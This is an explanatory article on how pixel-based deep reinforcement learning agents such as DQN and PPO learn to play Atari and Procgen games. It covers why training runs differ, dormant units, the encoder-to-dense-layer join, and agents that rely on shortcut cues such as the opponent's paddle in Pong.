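# Why deep reinforcement learning agents that act from images succeed or fail, and why it is hard to tell

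## How an agent learns to act from images, and what explaining it would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The agent is pixel-based if the network's only input is images, without a list of objects or their positions. Researchers have trained pixel-based agents to play games, navigate buildings, drive cars, handle objects with a robot arm and locate objects in photographs.

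The approach took its present form when Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The networks beat every earlier learning method on six of the games and a human expert on three. Most earlier systems had relied on screen features that people chose by hand, but these networks had to find their own. That made the result impressive, but it also made the agents hard to understand, because nobody had written down rules for choosing an action that could be consulted to explain a particular move.

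### From image to action and back

The game draws a screen. The network takes the screen as input and outputs an action, such as "move the paddle up". The game carries out the action, updates its internal record of where everything is, changes the score if somebody scored, and draws the next screen. The reward for that step is the change in the score. The cycle repeats until the game ends. Mnih and colleagues gave the agent access only to the screens, the rewards, the end-of-game signal and the list of allowed actions, not to the internal record.

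The function that turns screens into actions is the *policy*. It can pick out a single action or assign a probability to each. Training aims to increase the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

$r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The usual Atari setting is 0.99, which *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) lists among the standard choices. At that setting, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now, and one scored 1,000 steps from now counts for less than 0.0001. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the discounted return from the current situation onwards. It depends on the policy as well as the screen, because a better player can expect a higher return from the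 same position.

One screen often leaves out something the agent needs. A still picture of Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The usual remedy is *frame stacking*, in which the network receives the last four screens as a single input. Mnih and colleagues shrank each screen to 84 by 84 pixels and removed the colour, and *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) still uses that format. Four frames are enough to show motion, but they don't show anything that left the screen a few seconds ago.

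### DQN: learning what each action is worth

These networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*, with high values wherever the image matches that filter's pattern. Later layers do the same to the channels of earlier ones. The 2013 network had two such layers, with 16 and then 32 filters. A layer of 256 units then combined information from the whole screen and fed into one output for each allowed action.

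Mnih and colleagues called this a Deep Q-Network, or DQN. Its output for an action $a$ in situation $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return if the agent takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The true return is unknown when the agent acts, so DQN trains each estimate towards one made a step later, based on slightly more information.

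1. The agent plays, usually taking the action with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one, so that it comes across things it would otherwise never try. Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
2. Each step goes into a replay memory: the screens, the action, the reward and the screens that followed. The memory holds the latest million frames.
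3. The algorithm draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target for each, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the situation that followed.
4. It changes the network's weights a little, so as to shrink the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$.

Suppose the network estimates 0.70 for moving up, the move brings no reward, and the highest estimate on the next screen is 0.80. The target is then 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.792, and the estimate for "up" rises slightly toward it. When the agent scores, the reward enters the target for that one step, and over many updates the estimates for the moves that led there rise too.

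The random draws matter because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order learns badly. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching off the replay memory severely worsened performance. Later versions of DQN also compute the target with an older copy of the network, which Daley and Amato refresh every 10,000 steps, so that the target stays fixed between refreshes.

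During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. The published scores still counted rewards at their full size, so even in this founding experiment the agent was optimising something slightly different from the score people judged it by.

### PPO: adjusting the odds

The other widely used algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In PPO, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A separate output, sometimes from a separate network, estimates the value function.

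Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps. For each step the algorithm then works out the *advantage*, roughly how much better things turned out than the value function had forecast. If the advantage is positive, training makes that action more likely in that situation, and if it is negative, less likely. Since one batch of play is a noisy guide, PPO limits how far it can push the policy. Write $\rho_t$ for the new probability of the action divided by the old one and $\hat{A}_t$ for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

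$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action that had probability 0.20 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.24 does not improve the training objective any further. The algorithm makes several passes over the batch, then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. Schulman and colleagues compared results on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that random play was 0 and the best result was 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit on probability changes and −0.39 without it.

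The two algorithms leave different things to explain. DQN's outputs are forecasts of reward, while PPO's action outputs are only tendencies to act, and its forecast of reward is elsewhere in the network.

### Atari and Procgen

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and most of the work on pixel-based agents has used it. The same network design and training procedure serve for every game, although the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Raw scores also mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them:

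$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so results run from −21 to 21. In the figures that Daley and Amato reproduce, random play averages −20.7, the human reference 9.3 and DQN 18.9. DQN therefore beats random play by 39.6 points and the human does so by 30.0, which gives DQN a score of 132%. In the same table, DQN gets 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored, and 1,707% on Boxing. The Boxing figure is so high mostly because the human beat random play by only 4.2 points. The percentage also depends on which human is used as the reference. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that some studies use an average player and others the best on record.

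Researchers still test agents on Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports human-normalised scores. Specialised agents also still do well against general ones. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which are general systems that take in both images and text, play 20 of the games, pausing the action while each model computed its move. PPO agents trained for a single game were available for 16 of these and came first on 14, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though newer models than these existed by then.

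Atari is limited as a test because an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations, so a high score could come from skill or from memorising a route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to separate the two. Procgen has 16 games in which a program generates each new level, varying the layout, the artwork and the placement of objects. The agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, without frame stacking, and has 15 actions. It trains on a fixed set of levels, normally 500, or 200 on the easy setting, and is then tested on levels drawn from the full range. The change from training levels to test levels is a mild case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets later.

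In almost every game, agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Cobbe and colleagues also imitated the Atari setup by training agents on levels in one fixed order. These agents seemed to make steady progress as they became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

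### What the score leaves open

We can ask three questions about a Pong agent that scores 132%. The first is which parts of the input its action depends on. It might position its paddle using the ball, or using the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball and so carries much of the same information. The second is what the network computes from that input. If it uses the ball, it could predict the ball's path, keep the paddle level with the ball, or have a fixed response to each of many familiar screens. The third is why training produced that computation and not another that would have scored as well.

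An agent can score well even when it has learned by practising in a poor simulator of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that learn such a simulator, called a "world model", and practise inside it. Lu and colleagues froze each simulator and trained a new policy entirely inside it. For the agent called STORM, the original policy scored 18.7 in the real game and the new one scored −21.0, the lowest possible score. For Simulus, the score fell from 20.8 to −11.6. In the simulated games, balls vanished or turned round in mid-flight. Each agent came from a single training run, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the pattern held across most of a 26-game set for the four agents tested there. Lu and colleagues suspect that during the original training the simulator only has to be roughly right near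 the agent's current play, because fresh experience keeps correcting it. Their test partly supported this idea.

An explanation of an agent has to specify how the network's outputs become actions, because the same weights can produce policies with very different scores. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on the Procgen game Miner and tested each one on new levels under two rules for choosing actions. Drawing actions from the network's probabilities gave an average score of 5.93, about five times the 1.17 of random play. Always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, worse than random, in all six runs. Keshari guesses that the second rule makes the agent repeat a failed path that random moves would eventually leave, though the experiments did not isolate the cause.

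### Prediction under intervention

We can judge an explanation of an agent by how well it predicts what the agent does when someone changes the image, the game or the network. If the agent follows the ball, moving the ball should move its paddle, and erasing the opponent should make no difference. If it follows the opponent instead, erasing the opponent should affect its paddle, but moving the ball should not. Watching more ordinary games would do little to show which explanation is right, because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together in those games.

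Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this standard to a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The claim was that agents aim for a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the image that affect the output, did light up around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, and the bright region did not follow. They also collected 46 claims based on such maps and found more direct experimental evidence for only three.

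The type of change matters. Blurring a patch of the screen makes a picture that the game could never draw, and a network's response to it may have little to do with normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead used a rebuilt version of the Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. They changed the game's internal state and let the game redraw the screen. This is better, but one change can still alter other things, since moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

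To test a claim about the network's computation, researchers have to change something inside the network, for example by predicting which ability will suffer when a channel is switched off and then switching it off. Testing a claim about why training produced that computation takes the most work, because researchers have to change something and train again, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000.

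An explanation has to do more than predict correctly, because a perfect copy of the network would do that without explaining anything. It also has to be short enough for a person to reason with, and shorter explanations will usually hold for a narrower range of changes.

### Why an image classifier is easier to explain

An image classifier assigns a photograph a label such as "cat". Somebody has already decided the right label for each training photograph, and the classifier's answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

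*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no set of correct answers to compare its actions with. Often several actions are equally good. Pong's six actions are three paddle movements, each with or without the fire button, and Keshari counted between 4 and 11 distinct actions among the 15 in Procgen games. When the ball in Pong is far away, nearly any move will do, so the agent's choice to go up rather than down may be arbitrary.

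Mnih and colleagues note that thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward. Because training optimizes the total reward over an episode, not the reward from the next move, a correct account of a single action can miss what the action was for. Delay also complicates experiments. If somebody shifts the ball by a few pixels, every later screen may differ, and the effect on the next action can be very different from the effect on the final score.

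The agent also produces part of its own training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the network currently favours moving left, its new data will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If its estimates then change to favour moving right, the new data will come mostly from the right. This feedback can leave the network stuck with a poor policy or make its estimates diverge. Replay memory reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Two runs of the same code that differ only in their early random moves can therefore learn from different experience, so an explanation of why an agent computes what it does may have to include the experience it happened to have during training.

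## Why one training run works and another does not

Two runs of the same code can produce agents of very different skill, and researchers can only partly explain why. Training is unstable because the network learns from its own estimates, its data change as its policy changes, and random numbers affect both. Researchers have also found units that stop working during training, and a weak point in networks that take images as input. Each of these problems might cause the bad runs or only accompany them.

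### Moving targets and shifting data

Unlike an image classifier's labels, DQN's training targets change as it learns, because its own network helps to compute them. In the earlier example, an estimate of 0.70 had a target of 0.792, which came from an estimate of 0.80 for the next screen. The two screens look almost the same, so a weight change that raises the first estimate will usually raise the second too. In the extreme case, where both always rise by the same amount, raising the first estimate by 0.092 to meet its target also raises the second to 0.892. That moves the target to 0.883 and leaves a gap of 0.091. The first estimate would have to reach 9.9 before the gap closed, even though a point in this game is worth 1.

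In practice, updates on other stored steps pull the estimates back, especially updates on steps where the agent scores. Computing the targets with an older copy of the network also helps, but the targets change each time that copy is refreshed.

The training data also shift as the policy changes. Replay memory softens this for DQN by keeping older games, but PPO keeps none, so a PPO policy that gets worse has only its own recent bad play to learn from.

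### Random seeds and details of the code

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random moves, among other things. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much seeds and other choices affect four algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts their most surprising result. They ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer, so some published improvements may have been luck. *Let's Play Again* (2019) adds that researchers can unintentionally bias a result by choosing which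 seeds to report.

Different programs for the same algorithm can also give drastically different results, as *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes in its summary of the same experiments. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied "code-level optimizations" in PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). These are additions that appear only in the code or that papers mention as minor details. They accounted for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO and changed how the methods functioned.

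This is compatible with Schulman and colleagues' finding that PPO did far worse without its limit on probability changes. TRPO also limits how far an update can move the policy, so having some limit may matter a great deal even though PPO's particular limit explains little of its lead over TRPO.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) studied the same question on a much larger scale, with more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated control tasks. It found that the actions the network tends to choose before training are surprisingly important, presumably because they determine the first data it learns from.

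Image-based agents vary between runs too. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained three Breakout agents from each of six sets of starting weights for the convolutional layers, and kept those layers frozen. Runs that shared a set differed by up to 16.45 points in average score during training. In Pong, matching runs differed by a factor of up to 1.8 in the number of steps they needed to reach a score of 18.

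Agents with similar scores can also differ internally. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two Pong agents with the same design but different seeds, whose best scores were 20.7 and 19.2. In a layer of 128 units, the first agent had 5 active and the second had 14. An explanation based on particular units may therefore hold for only one run.

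### Units that stop working

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn something new, and many networks lose some of it as training goes on. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to see this happening inside an agent. They gave each unit, or neuron, a score that compares its average output with the average for its layer:

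$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_i^{\ell}(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^{\ell}}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|h_k^{\ell}(x)|}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and $H^{\ell}$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is *dormant* if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a dormant neuron's average output is at most a tenth of the layer's average.

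In DQN agents, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues tested whether moving targets or shifting data caused the rise. When they trained a network to classify photographs with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but it jumped each time they shuffled the labels. They then trained DQN on a fixed collection of recorded games, so the data no longer shifted but the targets still moved. The number of dormant neurons still grew. It fell when they fixed the targets as well, which suggests that the moving targets caused the rise.

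The experiment with recorded games is the better evidence, since shuffling labels is a much more sudden change than an agent normally faces. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss is less of a problem when the task changes gradually.

It is harder to show that dormant neurons cause poor learning. In one test, Sokar and colleagues took a trained DQN network with many dormant neurons and trained it to copy a better agent. The trained network got worse, while a fresh network kept improving. But the two networks differed in all their weights, so the test shows a loss of plasticity but not that dormancy caused it. Deleting neurons as they became dormant didn't change the agent's score, which suggests that they weren't doing anything useful. If dormant neurons do harm, they probably do so by leaving the network with less capacity to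 learn later.

The more direct test was to revive the dormant neurons. A method called ReDo does this at regular intervals by giving each one new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The network's output hardly changes at first, but the neuron can learn again. ReDo helped most when the agent made more updates per step of play. DQN normally makes one update every four steps. When that rate rose to as much as two updates per step, its scores across 17 Atari games collapsed, but with ReDo they improved.

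Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or of the most active ones, made performance collapse, so resetting neurons doesn't help in itself. But this comparison can't completely isolate the effect of dormancy, because resetting an active neuron also destroys whatever it was computing.

Later results make dormancy look less like a general cause:

- Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, trained PPO agents on Procgen and saw the total share of dormant neurons fall during training. ReDo brought no gain in score. They suspect that this is because ReDo's inventors developed it for algorithms like DQN, and because their own training runs were fairly short.
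- In an image-classification task where new classes kept arriving, *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that a network with ReDo ended with 62.3% of its units dormant, against 50.0% without it.
- *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) shows the dormancy score struggling in a newer type of network that learns from images, and proposes measuring the training signal that reaches each neuron instead.

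PPO may still lose plasticity for other reasons. *PRIME* (2026) cites work by Juliani and Ash, who found PPO as susceptible as other algorithms, although several remedies developed for those algorithms did not help it. *SingularClip* (2026) describes two further mechanisms. The optimiser, which turns errors into weight changes, may still use averages from earlier tasks that move the weights in the wrong direction. The weights may also grow, so that a step of the same size changes the network less. If the overall size of the weights doubles, the effective learning rate halves.

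These mechanisms can occur together, so correlations are hard to interpret. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large, fully connected networks develop more dormant neurons and receive weaker training signals, while networks with most connections removed largely avoid both problems. This result doesn't show which of the two problems matters. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) still treats the cause of plasticity loss as an open theoretical question.

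### Where the encoder meets the dense layers

Larger networks usually classify images better, but widening an agent's network has often made the agent play worse. Much of the trouble seems to come from one place in the network. The network begins with an *encoder*, a stack of convolutional layers, followed by *dense* layers, in which every unit receives every number from the previous layer.

Many recent agents use a 15-layer encoder called Impala. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, it outputs 32 channels, each a grid of 8 by 8 numbers. The standard design flattens these into a list of 2,048 numbers and connects each one to all 256 units of the first dense layer. That takes 524,288 weights, about 84% of the whole network. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues became interested in this layer after a programming mistake removed nearly all of its weights, leaving the other layers unchanged, and the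 agent still played well.

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the connection between the encoder and the dense layers. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 20 Atari games with five runs per setting. Making every layer four times wider lowered the score. Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one, lowered the score by almost the same amount.

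They also ran the test in reverse. In a widened network, they kept only a tenth of the weights at the join and left the rest of the network fully connected. Performance improved under all three methods they tried for choosing which weights to keep, and it improved more than when they thinned the whole network. Changing the join alone can both produce the problem and relieve it, so the join is very likely a cause. The dense layer also had the largest share of dormant neurons, but that alone would not have shown whether dormancy came first.

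A simpler remedy is *global average pooling*, which replaces each channel's grid with the average of its values. In the Impala example, this reduces each of the 32 channels from 64 numbers to one, so the dense layer receives 32 numbers instead of 2,048, and the join needs 8,192 weights. Pooling improved Rainbow's scores across all 60 Atari games. On the 20-game set, it beat the more complicated remedies that Sokar and Castro compared it with.

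#### Is it the size of the join or its structure?

Pooling makes the join smaller, but it also changes what passes through it. Sokar and Castro found that taking the maximum of each grid worked less well than taking the average, although both give a join of the same size. They also greatly improved performance by making the encoder deeper while keeping the widened dense layer. Both results suggest that size is only part of the explanation.

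Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Obando-Ceron and colleagues had found that agents could benefit from larger networks if a "soft mixture of experts" replaced the dense layer. In this design, several small networks, called experts, each process weighted mixtures of the encoder's output. They attributed the benefit to the way the experts divide up the network's connections. *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) tested the parts of the design one by one. A single wide expert did about as well as several smaller ones. Letting each expert process more mixtures made little difference, and adding a layer to the ordinary network didn't help.

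The most important feature of the new design was that it didn't flatten the encoder's output. It kept the numbers for each position in the image together as a "token" and processed every token with the same weights. This improved a simplified version of Rainbow even without any experts. Shuffling the encoder's output before dividing it into tokens of the same size gave the worst result of all the arrangements the researchers tried, so it matters which numbers stay together. The explanation is still incomplete, because plain DQN gained little from the new design. The researchers suspect that Rainbow's different way of training its value estimates plays a part.

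Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues tested pooling with PPO on Procgen. Their largest pooled network scored 17% higher on new levels than the ordinary Impala network, with 35% fewer weights. They proposed that pooling helps because it makes the policy less sensitive to where things appear on the screen. To check this, they shifted the characters in the game Bigfish against a fixed background. The shifts changed the ordinary network's action probabilities a lot and the pooled network's much less.

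If this is why pooling helps, it should help less in games that keep the player at the centre of the screen. That was true of Coinrun and Ninja, especially early in training, but not of Caveflyer, and on harder levels the pooled network ended up ahead in these games too. On the easier setting, the two networks performed similarly on the levels they had trained on and differed mostly on new ones. Pooling therefore seems to help agents generalise in Procgen, whereas Rainbow's gains on Atari came in the same games it had trained on.

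#### Sharper images as a test

Higher-resolution images enlarge the join without changing the width of the layers. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) used this to test the diagnosis again in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, with a version of Procgen that draws the same scene at different resolutions. Going from 64 to 112 pixels a side makes the flattened list about three times as long. The pooled network kept improving up to 112 pixels, where it scored 0.674 on new levels, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible. The ordinary network did best at 80 pixels, scoring 0.527, and did worse at higher resolutions.

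Raising the resolution also shrinks the part of the scene that each output of the encoder depends on, because that patch of the image, the output's *receptive field*, stays 141 pixels wide. To separate the two effects, the researchers modified the ordinary network in several ways and tested each version at 96 pixels.

| Change to the ordinary network | Receptive field | Weights at the join | Result on new levels |
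|---|---|---|---|
| Larger filters | 281 pixels | Unchanged | No benefit |
| Coarser sampling in the first block | 204 pixels | Fewer | Modest gain |
| First dense layer cut from 256 units to 50 | 141 pixels | About a fifth | Clear gain |
| A fourth block of convolutional layers | 301 pixels | Fewer | Largest gain of the four |

Enlarging the receptive field didn't help by itself, but shrinking the join did. Cutting the dense layer to 50 units lowered the score on training levels and raised it on new ones, so at least part of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting.

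A large join isn't always harmful, however. On Procgen's hard setting, the ordinary network also improved with sharper images, even though its join grew. Dormancy in the dense layer can't explain why pooling helped these PPO agents, because the share of dormant neurons in that layer was about the same in both networks. In the ordinary network, dormant neurons were most common in some of the early convolutional layers.

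### What makes units die at the join

Norton investigated why units stop working in the layer after the encoder. Each unit in these networks outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit whose sum is negative for every screen always outputs zero, so it gets no training signal and is called *dead*.

Norton proposes that the cause is a large *offset*. The offset is the distance of the layer's average input from zero, divided by how much the inputs vary. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so all the screens give the layer very similar inputs, far from zero. A unit with random weights is then likely to be either on for all screens or off for all screens. The median offset was 27.54 in Pong and 2.90 in Breakout.

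The test used encoders with random weights that were never trained, so Norton could adjust the offset while keeping the encoder fixed. Subtracting the average screen from every Pong screen raised the number of live units, out of 64, from 3–6 to 59–63. Changing the offset after the encoder, with the screens left as they were, could raise or lower the number. Agents also learned faster with the average subtracted. All of them reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did within 50 million on ordinary screens.

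The number of live units is a poor guide to how well an agent has learned or will learn. The Pong results suggest that keeping units alive makes an agent learn faster, but when Norton subtracted the average screen in Breakout, more units survived and scores didn't clearly improve. Norton also tried a much lower learning rate for the layer after the encoder, which kept 36 to 46 units alive in Breakout, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate. Those agents scored lower, though the lower rate may itself have slowed their learning. In much longer runs, Pong agents had reached expert scores with only 3 to 8 live units.

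The offset itself may still affect learning, but Norton's experiments didn't isolate its effect, because changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs. The problem is probably milder in ordinary agents. When Norton let the encoder train as usual, the encoder reduced its offset early on, and a median of 53 of the 64 units were still alive at the end.

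## Agents that score well by relying on shortcuts

An agent can score well in training by relying on a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right action during training but is incidental to the task. The shortcut doesn't lower the agent's score until the cue stops matching the right action, which may never happen in an unmodified Atari game. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts by changing the game, but a lower score in the changed game is hard to interpret.

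### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A Pong player has to return the ball and get it past the opponent. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with its paddle, with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every ten frames while an agent made random moves for 100,000 frames. A correlation of 100% would let you calculate either height exactly from the other.

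Somebody who could see only the opponent's paddle could estimate the ball's height accurately enough to play. The typical error would be about 4 pixels if the ball spent equal time at every height in the 156-pixel range over which the player's paddle moves, and that paddle is 16 pixels tall.

The researchers noticed the problem in an agent that bases its decisions on quantities people can name, such as the distance between two objects. The agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then checked whether ordinary pixel-based agents had the same weakness. Their PPO agents averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, slightly above the human reference of 14.6. They tested these agents in a version of the game where the opponent is invisible but plays exactly as before. Hiding the opponent should matter little to an agent that follows the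 ball.

With the opponent invisible, the PPO agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents' scores dropped similarly. The agents could no longer return the ball. The game was still winnable, since an object-based agent that never received the opponent's position learned to play both with and without a visible opponent.

Saliency maps had not revealed this shortcut. For both PPO and DQN agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so somebody reading them would probably conclude that the agent watches the ball, moves to meet it and aims past the opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they don't show how the network uses the regions they highlight. The same highlights are also consistent with an agent that copies the opponent's paddle.

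The invisible-opponent test shows that the agents needed the opponent's paddle, but not that they ignored the ball. A network that used both positions might also fail when one of them disappeared, and there is some reason to think these agents used both. According to Delfosse and colleagues, a player usually scores by hitting the ball with the outer three pixels of the paddle, because the opponent easily returns a flat shot. An error of 4 pixels is rather large for aiming such a shot, so agents this good may have used the ball's position for the final adjustment.

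One reason training produces such a policy is that the opponent follows the ball in every game the agent plays, so tracking the opponent earns nearly the same reward as the intended policy of tracking the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more dependable cue.

The reward is also rare at first. An agent making random moves needed about 2,230 steps on average to score a point. The researchers gave an object-based agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. That cut the wait at the start of training to about 820 steps, and the trained agent did not rely on the opponent. So changing the reward can change which cue an agent learns to use, at least when the agent receives a list of objects. The same remedy might not work from pixels, because a pixel-based agent also has to learn to find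 the ball.

### The same reliance in a much smaller network

A second group, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), found the shortcut by looking at a network's weights. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, they trained PPO agents on their own version of Pong. Their network received six numbers instead of an image: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and its speed in each direction. During training they penalised connections between units, with a higher penalty for longer ones, and then removed the weakest connections. This left a network small enough to draw on a page. An agent with 37 of the original 435 parameters could still win every game.

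The sparse network kept strong connections to the opponent's position, even though it also received the exact position and speed of the ball. This version had no flicker, so the flickering ball can't be the whole explanation for the shortcut. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and trained again, agents could still win every game, which shows that the other inputs were enough to play without the shortcut.

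This is useful support, but Soligo and colleagues knew about the earlier finding, so they knew where to look. The penalty on connections may also favour a policy that needs few inputs. Comparing the heights of two paddles is a simple rule, whereas predicting where the ball will arrive requires the ball's position and speed as well. An unpenalised network that learns from images might rely on the paddles and the ball in different proportions.

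### Changing a game through the console's memory

To search for shortcuts in other games, researchers need a way to change those games. The makers of the Atari games did not publish the source code, so researchers cannot edit a rule and rebuild the game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) instead changed the games by altering values in the console's memory. A running game stores the position, colour and speed of its objects as numbers in memory cells. Once researchers know what a cell holds, they can overwrite it between frames, and the game continues from the new value.

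Freeway, in which the player has to cross a busy road, is easy to modify. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel side by side.

Pong takes more work to modify because two memory cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. The game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only changes to cell 21 have an effect. *HackAtari* uses cell 21 to create a "lazy" opponent, which stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. At each step, the program compares the ball's current and previous positions, and if the ball is heading towards the agent, it writes the opponent's old position into the cell.

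The first release contained 50 variations of 16 games. Some alter only colours, while others change how objects move, rearrange a level or remove a danger. The game itself draws the changed screen, as with the rebuilt games that Atrey and colleagues used.

### What a drop in score can mean

A lower score in a changed game has at least three possible causes, only one of which involves a shortcut. The screen may contain patterns the network has never processed, and these alone may make its outputs wrong. The rules or movements may have changed, so that a policy that was right before is now wrong. Or the agent may have relied on a shortcut, a cue it used in place of the task, and the change broke that cue.

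The *HackAtari* experiments included a helpful control. The researchers tested PPO agents trained on the original game, and they also trained new PPO agents directly on each changed version. If the new agents do well, the changed game isn't too hard for this kind of network. We can then ask how much of the achievable performance carried over from the original training:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{original agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{retrained agent} - \text{random play}}$$

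Here all the scores come from the changed game. The table gives the published averages and the share that follows from them.

| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | Retrained agent, changed game | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 75% |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 70% |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 36% |
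| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 15% |
| Boxing, only one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 14% |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Each average comes from three training runs, and some vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the last column mean little.

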